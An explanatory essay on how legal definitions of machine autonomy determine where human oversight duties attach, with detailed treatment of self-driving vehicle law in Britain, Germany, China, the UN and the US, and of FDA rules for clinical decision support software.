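# How legal definitions of machine autonomy decide where human oversight obligations attach

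## How a definition of autonomy switches a legal duty on

In law, a machine is autonomous, roughly, when it carries out a task without a person directing each step. Lawmakers have written separate tests of autonomy for cars that steer themselves, software that reads medical scans, programs that place orders on a stock exchange and weapons that select their own targets. Duties of human oversight depend on the wording of these tests. Human oversight is a person's supervision of a machine, and it includes review before the machine acts, monitoring while it acts and the power to stop it. If a definition covers only one of two nearly identical machines, that one may need a trained supervisor while the other may need nobody. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for people who draft and interpret such laws, starts from the premise that AI has no single correct definition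 and that the choice of definition affects scope, enforcement and the authority of institutions, which is also true of autonomy.

### The parts of an oversight rule

An oversight rule has four parts. The trigger is the condition that makes a duty apply. The duty is what someone must then do, and the duty-bearer is the person or organisation that must do it. The moment of assessment is when a regulator or court checks the machine against the trigger, which can be when an engineer designs it, a company sells it, or someone uses it.

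Suppose a town passes this bylaw: "The operator of a delivery robot that can cross a road without a person's command shall keep a trained person able to stop it within two seconds." The robot's ability to cross without a command triggers the operator's duty to keep a trained person ready to stop it. The word "can" makes this duty depend on the robot's design, so it applies even if the operator has always steered the robot across roads by remote control. If the bylaw said "crosses" instead of "can cross", the duty would begin only when the robot first crossed a road without a command. If it said "that the maker advertises as able to cross", the duty would depend on the maker's advertising.

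If the law defines autonomy by a machine's design, a regulator can check the design once, before anyone gets hurt, but will miss the owner who runs the machine in a way its designer never planned. A definition based on actual use follows the risk more closely, but leaves the operator unsure from one day to the next whether the duty applies.

The ISO/SAE standard on driving automation (2021) applies the design approach to people as well as machines. Under that standard, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is engaged is still the driver, because the role depends on what the system's design expects of the person. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how American and European law already handles people in automated decisions, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn against a related mistake, which is to confuse a system's capacity to run alone with whether a human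 takes part in practice. A car able to drive itself everywhere may still have a person at the controls, for instance because the law gives that person a reason to drive.

### Four kinds of oversight duty

The duty can take four forms. A person may have to approve an action beforehand, monitor the machine while it runs, be ready to take over, or be able to stop it. A rule may impose several of these at once.

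Each form of human oversight has different requirements. Approval requires time and information before every action. Monitoring requires steady attention, even through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Someone who must be ready to take over may look away, but needs early enough warning and well-practiced skills. The power to stop requires a working control and a situation in which stopping does less harm than continuing. For example, a delivery robot that stops in the middle of a road is still a hazard.

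Approval differs from the other three more than it seems to. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare two neighbouring steps on an established scale of automation. On the lower step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. On the higher one, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role has changed in kind. A machine that needs approval waits if the human is absent, whereas a person with a veto can only redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself.

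Lawmakers can also split a duty between two parties. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes such a split in the EU AI Act. The design of a high-risk system must let people override and stop it, and the organisation that uses the system must supply competent staff with the authority to do so; each requirement is of little use without the other.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature instead uses three labels that have an especially long history in the debate over autonomous weapons. Usually, a human "in the loop" takes part in each decision, a human "on the loop" supervises and can step in, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. These labels are useful in conversation but too imprecise for a statute.

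Writers disagree about when a person is in, on or out of the loop. Baum and Laux count a person as in the loop only if the process can produce no output without that person. Crootof and colleagues include anyone involved in a particular decision, even a supervisor whom others would place on the loop. The meaning of "out of the loop" is even less settled. In a British aviation glossary, BSI's *human out of the loop* (2024) reserves the phrase for systems in which a human cannot intervene. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, uses it for systems that run without routine intervention, within preset safety limits and with a fallback. Under the infrastructure definition, but not the aviation one, a ban on out-of-the-loop control would cover a power-grid controller that an engineer could shut down but normally leaves alone.

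The same label can also cover duties that a law has to keep apart. *Machine or Robot* (Totaro, 2023), a legal study of self-driving vehicles, places the driver on the loop at both Level 2 and Level 3 of the industry's scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). But a Level 2 driver must watch the road throughout, while a Level 3 driver only has to take over when the car requests it.

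Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where the loop begins and ends. In Crootof and colleagues' example of a lift, no human takes part if the task is only to move the cabin to the requested floor, but the passenger makes most of the decisions if the task includes choosing the floor and calling the cabin. Baum and Laux show that one person can hold several positions in relation to the same machine. They describe a car that needs confirmation for each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing, but has no real-time control over the braking, though someone who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand has some influence. Human review can also come after a decision. A reviewer who reads a recruitment system's logs every Friday can change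 how it behaves the next week, but too late for the applicant it rejected on Tuesday.

None of the labels shows whether the human does any good. Crootof and colleagues deliberately leave effectiveness out of their definition because the law so often places people in automated processes without making sure that they can perform their role. Effective intervention means that someone has the chance to change or stop an action, and has the information, time, competence and authority to do so. Nominal human involvement means that a person is formally part of the process but does not affect the outcome in practice. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop, but their involvement is nominal. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making the human a scapegoat.

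### What "autonomy" can mean

A legal duty often depends on whether a machine is "autonomous", or on a similar term. In philosophy, autonomy is the ability to set one's own rules and follow them. The University of Queensland's *Autonomy* explains that engineers usually mean something more modest, since designers and operators set the machine's goals. But bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a German research institute, cites an international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, that defines an autonomous system as "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside control. A law using that definition would apply to very few machines now in service. There are four competing meanings that are less demanding, and the delivery robot can illustrate each.

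The broadest definition of autonomy is the absence of human action, as when a robot moves and nobody is steering it. An inspector can easily observe this, but the definition also covers fire alarms and airbags, which, as bidt points out, have long acted without human control.

In a narrower sense, autonomy means choosing how to carry out a task. The robot receives an address and works out for itself how to get there. Totaro wants the law to require both this independence and the absence of direct human control, and compares the machine to a clerk who is sent on an errand but decides on the spot how to carry it out. On this view, if a human validates each step of the plan, the human remains in control and few new legal problems arise. If the machine runs alone on fixed commands, its behaviour is predictable and older rules on machinery are adequate. The difficulty arises when nobody directs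 or can fully foresee the individual steps.

Autonomy can also mean the ability to adapt, as when the robot learns from its trips which kerbs tip it over. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard AI textbook, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts and learning. *Humanwashing* (2026) notes that the British government's 2023 white paper on AI lists adaptivity and autonomy as two separate traits. A robot whose software never changes after it leaves the factory can therefore have plenty of autonomy in the white paper's sense but little in the textbook's.

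Finally, autonomy can be permission to act. The town licenses the robot to cross roads unaccompanied. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), written for the US Department of Defense, describes autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity within specific boundaries. People can grant or withdraw this kind of autonomy without changing the machine.

A robot can pass some of these tests and fail others. If it follows a painted line across an empty yard with nobody around, it clearly passes only the test of acting without a human. If it plans its own route and learns from experience while a guard directs every crossing by remote control, it chooses means and adapts, but a human is acting at the crossings, which the bylaw covers.

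Each sense of autonomy also comes in degrees, and a machine can be autonomous in one function but not in another. The University of Queensland measures the degree by how often a human must interact with the machine and by how detailed the instructions have to be. These measures can give different results. An aircraft that needs every coordinate and altitude before take-off, then flies for ten hours without human intervention, has a lot of autonomy by the first measure and little by the second. Since a legal trigger must either apply or not, its drafters have to decide which function counts, which measure to use and where to set the threshold.

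Definitions that measure autonomy by the level of human oversight are unsuitable as triggers for an oversight duty. The aviation glossary from BSI (2024), for example, defines autonomy as a scale describing the level of human oversight and control. This works as a description but would be circular in an oversight law. A firm that hires a supervisor to comply with the law makes its machine less autonomous, and may then no longer be subject to the duty.

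### Automation, agents and capability

Automation is the performance of a process by automatic means, and definitions differ on when it becomes autonomy. The Defense Science Board considers a system autonomous only if it can compose and select among courses of action; a system governed by prescriptive rules that permit no deviation is merely automated. Under ISO's (2022) vocabulary for ship systems, automation is autonomous when people have designed and verified it to run without human assistance under certain conditions. A ferry that follows rigid rules to cross a harbour, and has been designed and verified to do so without a crew, is therefore autonomous under the ISO definition but only automated under the Defense Science Board's.

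These distinctions are hardest to apply to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a sequence of actions, using tools that can change things outside it. Many current agents consist of a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, inside software that gives it memory and access to tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Asked to move a user's Tuesday meetings, an agent might read the calendar, write to the other participants, read their replies and continue until the new times are fixed. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much they can affect their surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks they can handle). No standard definition exists. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's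 "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which stresses the absence of human action, with Anthropic's account of models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which stresses the choice of means. A summary of a draft US bill, *AI AGENT Act* (Senator Warner's office, 2026), includes systems that act "autonomously or according to preestablished rules or objectives", which seems wide enough to cover much ordinary automation. The EU AI Act does not define "AI agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out.

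Agents also show why autonomy is separate from capability, meaning how well a system performs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as the developers' decision. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it works through sums all day unsupervised. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy, but a score on a capability test cannot stand in for a measure of autonomy. Where a user can switch the consultation off, an assessment at the design stage may record a default that the user soon changes.

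### Two directions

Some laws add oversight duties when a machine is found to act on its own, while others release a person from monitoring it and move responsibility to a company. The EU AI Act leans toward adding duties. The European Commission may consider how autonomously a system acts when assessing risk. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), more autonomous systems are therefore more likely to be classed as high-risk and to need more oversight. Totaro's account of vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 shows the reasoning for releasing a person from monitoring. The person inside only chooses a destination, so "user" is a better word than "driver", and the user receives a service over which he or she may have no control.

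The town's bylaw adds a duty. A bylaw that removes one might read: "A person who sends out an autonomous robot need not watch it, and its maker answers for its conduct on the road." Even if both bylaws defined "autonomous" the same way, the person using the robot would argue the opposite position under each. Under the town's bylaw, the operator gains by showing that the robot is not autonomous, and a confirmation button that someone presses without reading may be enough to show this. Under the second, the person who sent the robot out gains by showing that it is autonomous, and the maker has reason to dispute that.

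If the definition in the first bylaw is too narrow, a robot that needs a supervisor goes without one. The second bylaw has the same effect if its definition is too wide, because it then requires someone to stop watching a robot that still needs watching.

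## Vehicles: who drives and who watches the road

Traffic law has long assumed that one person steers a vehicle, watches the road and is responsible for both. Automation can separate these tasks, because a car may hold its lane for an hour and still fail to recognise a ladder lying in the road. Regulators can describe this split using the terms in SAE J3016, the ISO/SAE standard on driving automation. The standard itself has no legal force, but UN and Chinese vehicle rules use similar categories.

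### How SAE J3016 divides driving

SAE J3016 calls real-time driving the "dynamic driving task". The task includes vehicle control (sustained steering, accelerating and braking) as well as detection and response (noticing, identifying and reacting to objects and events). It excludes choosing a destination or departure time, so a passenger who tells a robotaxi where to go is not driving it.

The standard also classifies cars by who performs the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. Either a person takes over, or the car brings itself to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder. The conditions a car is designed for are called its operational design domain, and may cover particular roads, speeds, weather and hours of the day. Together, these elements define six levels.

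| Level | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | None to set |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver, with some help from the system | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
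| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A higher level does not mean better driving. A shuttle that moves slowly around a fenced campus with nobody responsible for driving it may be Level 4, while a car that can handle most city driving but needs a driver to catch its mistakes is Level 2. The level applies to a feature, not the whole car, so one car may offer Level 2 in town and Level 3 on a motorway. A car whose only automation is emergency braking is Level 0, because the standard counts only sustained control.

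### Why the line between Levels 2 and 3 carries the legal weight

The driver's duty to watch the road ends at Level 3. Under the UN rules for driver control assistance systems (EUR-Lex version), these systems "support – but do not replace – a driver". Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage, because they are defined as able to handle every situation reasonably expected within their operating limits.

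Suppose a car runs into a stationary lorry while the person behind the wheel is reading an email. At Level 2, that person has neglected their main remaining task, watching the road. At Level 3, if there was no request to take over and no evident failure, they have done what the design allowed, and attention turns to the company behind the system. This is true even if the two cars had the same cameras and software.

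Someone has to be ready to take over driving at Level 3 but not at Level 4, where that person can be a passenger. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary that compares legal roles across countries, calls the Level 3 person a "fallback-ready user", who must be qualified to drive and stay receptive to alerts and evident failures.

### The British definition

Section 1(5) of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a similar distinction without using the levels. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".

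"Control" means control of the vehicle's motion. "Equipment" includes software and any outside electronics that interact with equipment in the vehicle, so a car that depends on a computer in a data centre can still meet the first condition.

The second condition depends on why someone is watching. A safety driver with hands hovering over the wheel is monitoring in the sense of the Act. A nervous passenger who stares at the road is not, because they have no plan to intervene, and neither is an engineer who reviews the footage the next morning, when it is too late to intervene. A control-room employee who has twelve cars on screen and can order any of them to stop is harder to classify. It is arguable whether a stop order counts as intervention "in the driving", and whether someone watching twelve cars can intervene immediately. The Act's interpretation section for this Part defines neither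 phrase.

Section 1(5) describes how a vehicle is travelling at a given moment. To be authorised, a vehicle must pass a separate "self-driving test". It must have been designed or adapted with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. Officials assess this for particular locations and circumstances, so a car may pass for motorways but fail for town centres.

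A car can still pass the test if a cautious owner watches the road, because it remains capable of travelling unwatched. The maker's intention matters more, because a vehicle whose feature was designed only for supervised use does not meet the first half of the test, however well it drives. The Secretary of State "may" authorise a vehicle that passes, and the authorisation sections do not require a company to apply.

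### Who owes what under the Act

The Act gives the most relief to the "user-in-charge", a person who sits in an authorised vehicle, in a position to control it, while an authorised feature drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, that person commits no offence arising from the way it was driven.

The relief can end after a "transition demand", the car's request that the user take control. The Secretary of State must set requirements designed to ensure that anyone who might lawfully be in charge, including disabled users, can perceive the demand and has enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, give another alert when the time runs out, and deal safely with a user who never responds. Once that time has run out, the user is responsible for the driving again, except for offences that result from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response.

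The user-in-charge is still the driver for most other purposes. The immunity does not cover the person's own fitness or qualifications, unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that they choose to leave. They also may not engage the feature when the car is in an obviously dangerous state. In a criminal case, the user has to prove that they were in charge at the time and, usually, that no transition period had run out, so the vehicle's records are valuable evidence.

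The user must also stay within reach of the controls. If they climb into the back seat and nobody replaces them, no one is in position to control the vehicle. That is an offence unless the vehicle is using a feature authorised for journeys without a user-in-charge and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle causes a death.

Responsibility for how the car drives passes to the "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person that every authorisation must name. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. Under the Act, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence with an individual in control, assuming that nothing can be proved about that individual's state of mind. This definition removes the need to decide whether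 a machine can be careless. Even one infraction is a ground for varying, suspending or withdrawing the authorisation, and the regulator can also impose fines.

Where nobody in the vehicle needs to be in charge, a licensed operator takes general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act counts a journey as "overseen" if the operator is subject to licensing requirements for it. This legal relationship does not by itself require anyone to watch the vehicle. If the regulations made an employee watch each vehicle, ready to intervene at once, the vehicle would no longer be travelling autonomously under section 1(5). An operator can instead rely on the car to report problems. Whether its staff have a chance to intervene effectively will depend on the licensing rules.

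### What is in force in Britain

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but *Automated Driving Roles* lists the full authorisation and licensing regimes as not yet in force. Section 2 bars the Secretary of State from authorising any vehicle until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, and the statement requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) put a draft of the statement out for consultation in June 2026. A separate permit scheme for pilot passenger services can relax the taxi and bus rules, but a permit does not make its holder a self-driving entity or a licensed operator.

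The draft contains ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, responding to the emergency services and operating only within design limits. Its minimum standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. The Department for Transport considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because early deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results.

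None of the ten principles states that the vehicle must drive without human monitoring, which the department considers implicit. The statute requires it, so the omission does not change the law, but it may affect the evidence. A car could display every listed behaviour during trials with an engineer at the wheel, and an assessor would still need to know how often the car had relied on the engineer's attention. The draft also leaves the handover from car to user to other parts of the framework.

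### Germany, China and the United Nations

German law requires a human supervisor even when nobody sits behind the wheel. *Automated Driving Roles* describes the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, as a natural person, in the vehicle or elsewhere, who can approve defined alternative manoeuvres or switch off the automated function. The supervisor does not have to drive or watch the road continuously. When a car cannot continue within its ordinary rules, for example because a van blocks the lane, it proposes a manoeuvre and supplies the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre instead, the German Road Traffic Act requires the car to check it and reject it if it would endanger someone. Britain assigns the comparable duty to an organisation and leaves the staffing to regulations.

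China has separate mandatory standards for combined driver assistance (Level 2) and automated driving (Levels 3 and 4). AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the assistance standard. The automated driving standard, GB 44721-2026, came out on 30 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a briefing for European industry, the system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human, and a Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver is ready to resume control. The manufacturer must also explain the system's limits and the user's responsibilities in places such as dashboards and websites, as well as in the owner's manual.

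A technical standard does not determine who pays after a crash. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a running guide to the country's rules, reports that a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, includes nine articles on automated vehicles. In September, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance directing courts to apply existing civil and traffic law in the meantime, including in driver-assistance cases that involve both driver fault and a vehicle defect. The guidance also provides remedies for false or misleading statements about a car's level of automation.

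The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two parallel texts on 24 June 2026, a date given in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Both cover systems that perform the entire dynamic driving task, but they work through different treaties. The global technical regulation has no direct effect in a country until that country writes it into law. This suits both the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and countries where an authority approves each type before sale. The other text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, would let countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals.

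According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the regulation was expected to enter into force within about a month, but it is still a draft. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

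The UN texts classify features by whether they need a human as a fallback. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an industry summary, explains that an ADSF-1 feature needs a "fallback user" who resumes control on request, while an ADSF-2 feature does not. The system must check that this user is ready before it hands over control. If no user responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. The fallback user must sit inside the vehicle, so a company cannot use a remote employee in this role. This requirement is narrower than SAE J3016, which allows a remote fallback-ready user.

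Regulators will judge compliance largely from the manufacturer's own safety case. The drafting group's co-chair, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), said at a March 2026 session that the texts rely more on safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes it easier to cover systems that do not yet exist, but it gives manufacturers much of the work of showing that no human needs to watch the road.

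### A car that drives itself but needs watching

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, changes lanes and handles junctions in city traffic, but Tesla instructs the driver to pay attention and be ready to take over. It is an SAE Level 2 system because the driver remains responsible for noticing and responding to anything the system does not handle. Under section 1(5) of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the car is not travelling autonomously because an individual is monitoring it, even though equipment controls it.

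If the driver of an unauthorised car falls asleep, nobody is monitoring the car, and on a literal reading it has begun to travel autonomously. But the immunity covers only the user-in-charge of an authorised vehicle, so the sleeping driver remains an ordinary driver who has failed to watch the road.

California's permit rules also cover only technology that can drive without a human's active control or monitoring, which excludes assistance systems that need a driver. Authorities have used other powers against Tesla. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled consumers. It dropped a threatened licence suspension in February 2026 after Tesla changed its marketing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October 2025 into about 2.9 million Teslas,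 after reports that cars using the company's driver-assistance system had run red lights or entered opposing lanes. Neither authority had to decide that the cars were autonomous. Consumer protection and defect law can apply to a supervised system, but usually only after it is on the road, and neither gives the driver the legal protection of a user-in-charge.

### Remote staff who help without driving

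A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel may still rely on people working remotely. SAE J3016 distinguishes a remote driver, who performs at least part of the driving task, from a remote assistant, who supplies information or advice while the system keeps driving. California adopted a similar distinction in its 2026 rules. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, the state dropped a proposal to require individual permits for assistants but kept the requirement that manufacturers qualify and train them and keep records. Under the EU definition quoted by DGITM (2024), a French transport directorate, a remote intervention operator likewise "shall not drive" the vehicle.

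The boundary between advising a car and driving it is harder to apply than these definitions suggest. Suppose a robotaxi is stuck behind a delivery van, and an employee in a control room draws a path around the van for the car to follow. The employee is giving advice if the car checks the path, watches for oncoming traffic and can refuse, but is driving if the car simply carries out the employee's steering and braking commands. The employee may use the same screen and mouse in both cases, so an inspector would need to know whether the car could reject the instruction, and whether the car or the employee was responsible for noticing a cyclist on the way.

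UN negotiators have not settled the terms either. According to a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), draft Regulation No. 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would use both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" to mean that the system needs support with tactical functions but continues to perform the entire driving task. SAE J3016 counts tactical decisions, such as when to overtake, as part of that task, so the two statements are consistent only if advising on a manoeuvre is different from performing it.

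A related problem is that the British definition sets no limit on how many vehicles one person can watch and still count as monitoring each of them. Shanghai's measures of October 2026, as reported in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, start from one remote safety officer per vehicle and allow up to three vehicles per officer with approval. If an officer watches a single car in order to take over immediately, that car would not be travelling autonomously under the British definition, even though its driver's seat is empty. With three cars the answer is less clear, because the officer may be looking at another screen when something goes wrong.

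### Waymo and the freeway closure

Waymo's driverless cars have no fallback user on board, but a regulator can still restrict where they drive. *Fortune* (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets.

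California reduced Waymo's operating limits rather than ordering it to put a person back behind the wheel, so the cars could still drive themselves where the problem had not arisen. Britain's Act would allow the same response, since authorisations specify locations and circumstances and the Secretary of State can vary them. Two of the draft British principles also fit the incident closely, because they call for vehicles to comply with temporary restrictions such as roadworks and to respond safely to instructions from emergency services.

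Identifying a responsible human is harder. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, if nobody is in the driver's seat, California treats the person who causes the technology to engage as the operator. Texas treats the engaged system itself as the operator, but generally issues the traffic citation to the vehicle's owner or the holder of the commercial authorisation. Neither state's definition of the operator identifies who could have stopped the car at the barrier. A remote assistant may have been able to help, but only if the car detected that it needed help or someone happened to be watching.

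### The incentive to keep a nominal supervisor

Suppose two companies have identical driving software. One sells it in Britain as driver assistance and tells customers to watch the road, and those customers are responsible for the driving. The other seeks authorisation, names a self-driving entity, and risks fines or suspension when a car breaks a traffic rule. As the software becomes more reliable, the first company's customers have less to do and their supervision can more easily become nominal, but the company's legal advantage from having them supervise does not shrink in the same way.

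A company that sells its car as supervised gives up the chance to offer customers time to read or sleep, or to run a taxi without a driver. Part 4 of the Act also restricts certain terms to authorised vehicles and targets communications likely to confuse people about what a car can do. These rules make it harder to sell a supervised car as a self-driving one, but they have less effect on a company that labels its car honestly and still benefits when customers stop paying attention.

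Defenders of the British approach can reply that a sharp line protects users from blame. Without one, a company could encourage people to relax and then argue after a crash that they should have been watching. Under the Act, a user-in-charge who has received no transition demand does not have to justify looking away. This protection still applies if the government withdraws an authorisation and the user could not reasonably have known about the withdrawal.

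This argument is strong for people in vehicles authorised as self-driving. For drivers of other vehicles, the same clarity places the blame more firmly on them, whether or not they can stay attentive enough to supervise the car. Experiments on monitoring and the fatal 2018 test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, give reason to doubt that they can. A law could reduce the incentive by ignoring the company's instructions and considering only what the car can do, but it would have to distinguish a finished product with a token supervisor from a prototype whose safety driver prevents a collision every week.

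## Medicine: whether a clinician can check the recommendation

A doctor reading a software recommendation can often take several minutes to look at the patient's chart and disagree, while a driver supervising a car may have a second or two to catch its mistake. US device law relies heavily on this difference. When software advises clinicians, regulators ask whether a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and rarely ask whether the software is autonomous. If a professional can review that basis and three other conditions hold, the software is not a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one.

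### The four conditions

Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A software function must meet all four conditions:

1. It does not take in or interpret medical images, signals from laboratory tests on samples such as blood, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
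3. Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or make recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, and the maker does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them when deciding about a patient.

The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026 and corrected on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that some of its limits had no clear basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the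 FDA made the January changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

The first condition concerns the software's input. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that advises a doctor using the stream is therefore a device, even if the doctor could check its advice just as easily. An ordinary photograph also counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose.

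The third condition excludes software that advises patients or their carers. The FDA also reads it to mean that software may inform a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it, so software that gives a single specific instruction rather than a list of treatment options does not qualify. In its January 2026 guidance, the agency kept this reading but said it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that suggests a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge that only one option is appropriate. The enforcement policy is also weaker than an exemption, because the agency can change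 it without a change in the law.

Software that fails any of the conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E) may need FDA review before sale, and that duty falls on the manufacturer. Software that meets them all is exempt because a professional is supposed to check its recommendations, but the section does not require the professional to do so. The fourth condition also depends on what the manufacturer intends, so the software does not become a device merely because doctors in one hospital accept every suggestion within two seconds.

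### When there is no time to review

The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. For example, software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the enforcement policy. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device even if it uses only information from the patient's record.

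The 2022 guidance placed this limit under the third condition. Covington reports that the FDA moved it to the fourth, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the same move for automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The new position makes more sense because urgency prevents review and makes a clinician more likely to defer to the machine. However, several of the FDA's examples of urgent alerts still cite the third condition as well as the fourth.

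The FDA also leaves "time-critical" undefined. It accepts software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, and rejects software that predicts in-hospital death from near real-time measurements. Many products fall between these two. The agency treats software that uses daily heart rate, blood pressure and similar readings to predict a hospital stay for heart failure as time-critical, although a doctor might have days to respond. A company whose software makes predictions a week ahead has little guidance on whether the FDA would consider it time-critical.

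### What the clinician must be able to see

Opaque software can still meet the fourth condition. The FDA applies the same test regardless of how complex the software is or whether its workings are secret. It recommends that the maker explain in plain language the software's method (such as machine learning), the data its developers relied on, and its performance in clinical studies. The clinician should also see relevant information about the patient, including which data are missing or unexpected.

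In one of the agency's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it names the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient matches their criteria and warns if information was missing from the record. In another, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the doctor has enough time and training to assess the studies behind it. It still fails, because the doctor cannot tell exactly which information it used, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

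Test results can help a doctor decide whether to trust the software in general, but they do not show why it recommended a biopsy for a particular patient. For that, the doctor needs to know which facts in the patient's record led to the recommendation. Makers can supply test results once, in the labelling, but they have to produce this second kind of explanation for every patient, which is much harder with a machine-learning model than with software that follows a published guideline.

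Few clinicians will read a validation study between appointments, and the FDA itself warns makers against overloading them with information. A product can still meet the fourth condition if it lets a conscientious doctor review its recommendations, even if most users never do.

### Three other ways to classify medical software

An appendix to the American Medical Association (AMA)'s billing codes, in force since 2022, classifies software by how much of the work it performs. "Assistive" software detects clinically relevant data without analysing them, for example by marking possible lesions on a scan. "Augmentative" software analyses or measures the data in a clinically meaningful way, for example by measuring the lesions. "Autonomous" software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion, such as that the patient has a disease, without a clinician's involvement at the time. With assistive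 and augmentative software, a clinician must still interpret the results and write the report.

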